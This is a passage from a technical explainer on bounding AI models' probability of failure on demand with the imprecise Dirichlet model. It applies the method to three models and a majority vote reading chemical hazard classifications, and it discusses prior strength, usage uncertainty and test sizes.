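For systems with a usage log, Tunctürk and colleagues replace the web-service method's single Dirichlet distribution with a set of Dirichlet distributions. Walley introduced this imprecise Dirichlet model in *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (1996), using the problem of drawing marbles from a bag without knowing which colours it contains.

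The assessor fixes the total strength of the prior, s, measured in imaginary demands, but lets the prior share t of any cell be anything between 0 and 1. If m of M logged demands fall in the cell, the posterior mean of its weight is

(m + st) / (M + s).

Letting t approach 0 and 1 gives the bounds

m / (s + M) and (m + s) / (s + M).

The lower bound on a cell's weight comes from assigning all the imaginary demands to other cells, and the upper bound comes from assigning them all to that cell. With s = 2, a cell that received 2 of 10 logged demands has a weight between 0.17 and 0.33. If it received 200 of 1,000, the range is 0.1996 to 0.2016. Before any demands are logged, the range is 0 to 1.

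These bounds do not depend on how the assessor divides the remaining demands into cells. With a single Dirichlet prior whose parameters all equal 1, the division changes the result. If 2 of 10 demands fall in a cell, its posterior mean weight is 0.25 when there are two cells in total and 0.10 when there are 20.

The assessor must choose s. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, suggests 1 or 2 and describes s as the number of observations needed to halve the initial width of the interval. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) finds that setting s = 2 narrows the bounds too quickly when a category has no observations. For example, if a subdomain is absent from a log of 100 demands, its upper bound is below 0.02. The paper instead lets the assessor set limits on the prior share and a range for s, which widens the result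 when the data contradict the prior.

The bounds cover only uncertainty about the prior mean. If 2 of 10 logged demands fall in a cell, the classical 95% interval for the cell's true weight is about 0.03 to 0.56, while the imprecise Dirichlet range is 0.17 to 0.33. For 200 of 1,000, the classical interval is about 0.18 to 0.23, roughly 25 times as wide as the imprecise Dirichlet range. To find the chance that the pfd exceeds a limit, an assessor therefore needs the full distributions in the set, not only their means.

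### How much width comes from usage and how much from the prior

Tunctürk and colleagues had no usage log for the hazard task, so they could not apply these formulas. They instead let the weight of single-statement substances range from 0.05 to 0.35. The imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2 would give an interval of about the same width, 0.30, after five logged demands.

Uncertain usage widened the vote's envelope by 0.0118, from 0.0264 to 0.0382. The researchers conclude that evidence about the models limits the claim more than evidence about usage does. The same calculation gives more varied results for the individual models.

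| System | Width with weight fixed at 0.20 | Width with weight from 0.05 to 0.35 | Added by usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.036 | 0.043 | 0.008 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.044 | 0.061 | 0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.038 | 0.146 | 0.108 |
| Vote | 0.026 | 0.038 | 0.012 |

For Qwen, usage contributes nearly three times as much as the prior, because its pfd differs greatly between the two subdomains. Voting reduces this difference, which makes the system less sensitive to the profile. If the weight's range were widened to between 0 and about 0.65, usage and the prior would contribute equally to the vote's envelope.

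The fixed-weight widths include no sampling uncertainty. Qwen's envelope for multi-statement substances runs from 0.423 to 0.437, but Qwen failed on three of only seven such substances, which gives a classical 95% interval of about 0.10 to 0.82. Counting by substance also widens the vote's envelope to 0.358, even with usage fixed. The case for testing more substances is therefore stronger for this system than the comparison of 0.0264 with 0.0382 suggests.

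### Testing more substances

When results are counted by substance, the envelopes for GPT-5-mini and the vote overlap almost completely, so the study cannot establish which is more reliable. The agreement between the calculated and observed votes is also a limited check, because both are based on the same runs.

The researchers chose the nine substances informally, including familiar ones such as ethanol and paracetamol. The models may have reproduced classifications from their training data instead of taking them from the page. If so, the results could overstate the models' reliability on obscure substances, which are probably the ones people most need to look up.

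Testing on saved pages also misses mistakes made by the earlier stages. If the first program opened the wrong page for 5% of substances, all three models would read the wrong page and the vote could not correct the error. The pfd of the whole system would then be about 0.05 or more, however accurate the reading stage was.

A larger test need not be expensive. With a uniform prior, 298 different substances drawn at random from actual use and read without failure would support 95% confidence in a pfd below 0.01. Having each of the three models read every substance once would take 894 calls, a little over three times as many as the study made.
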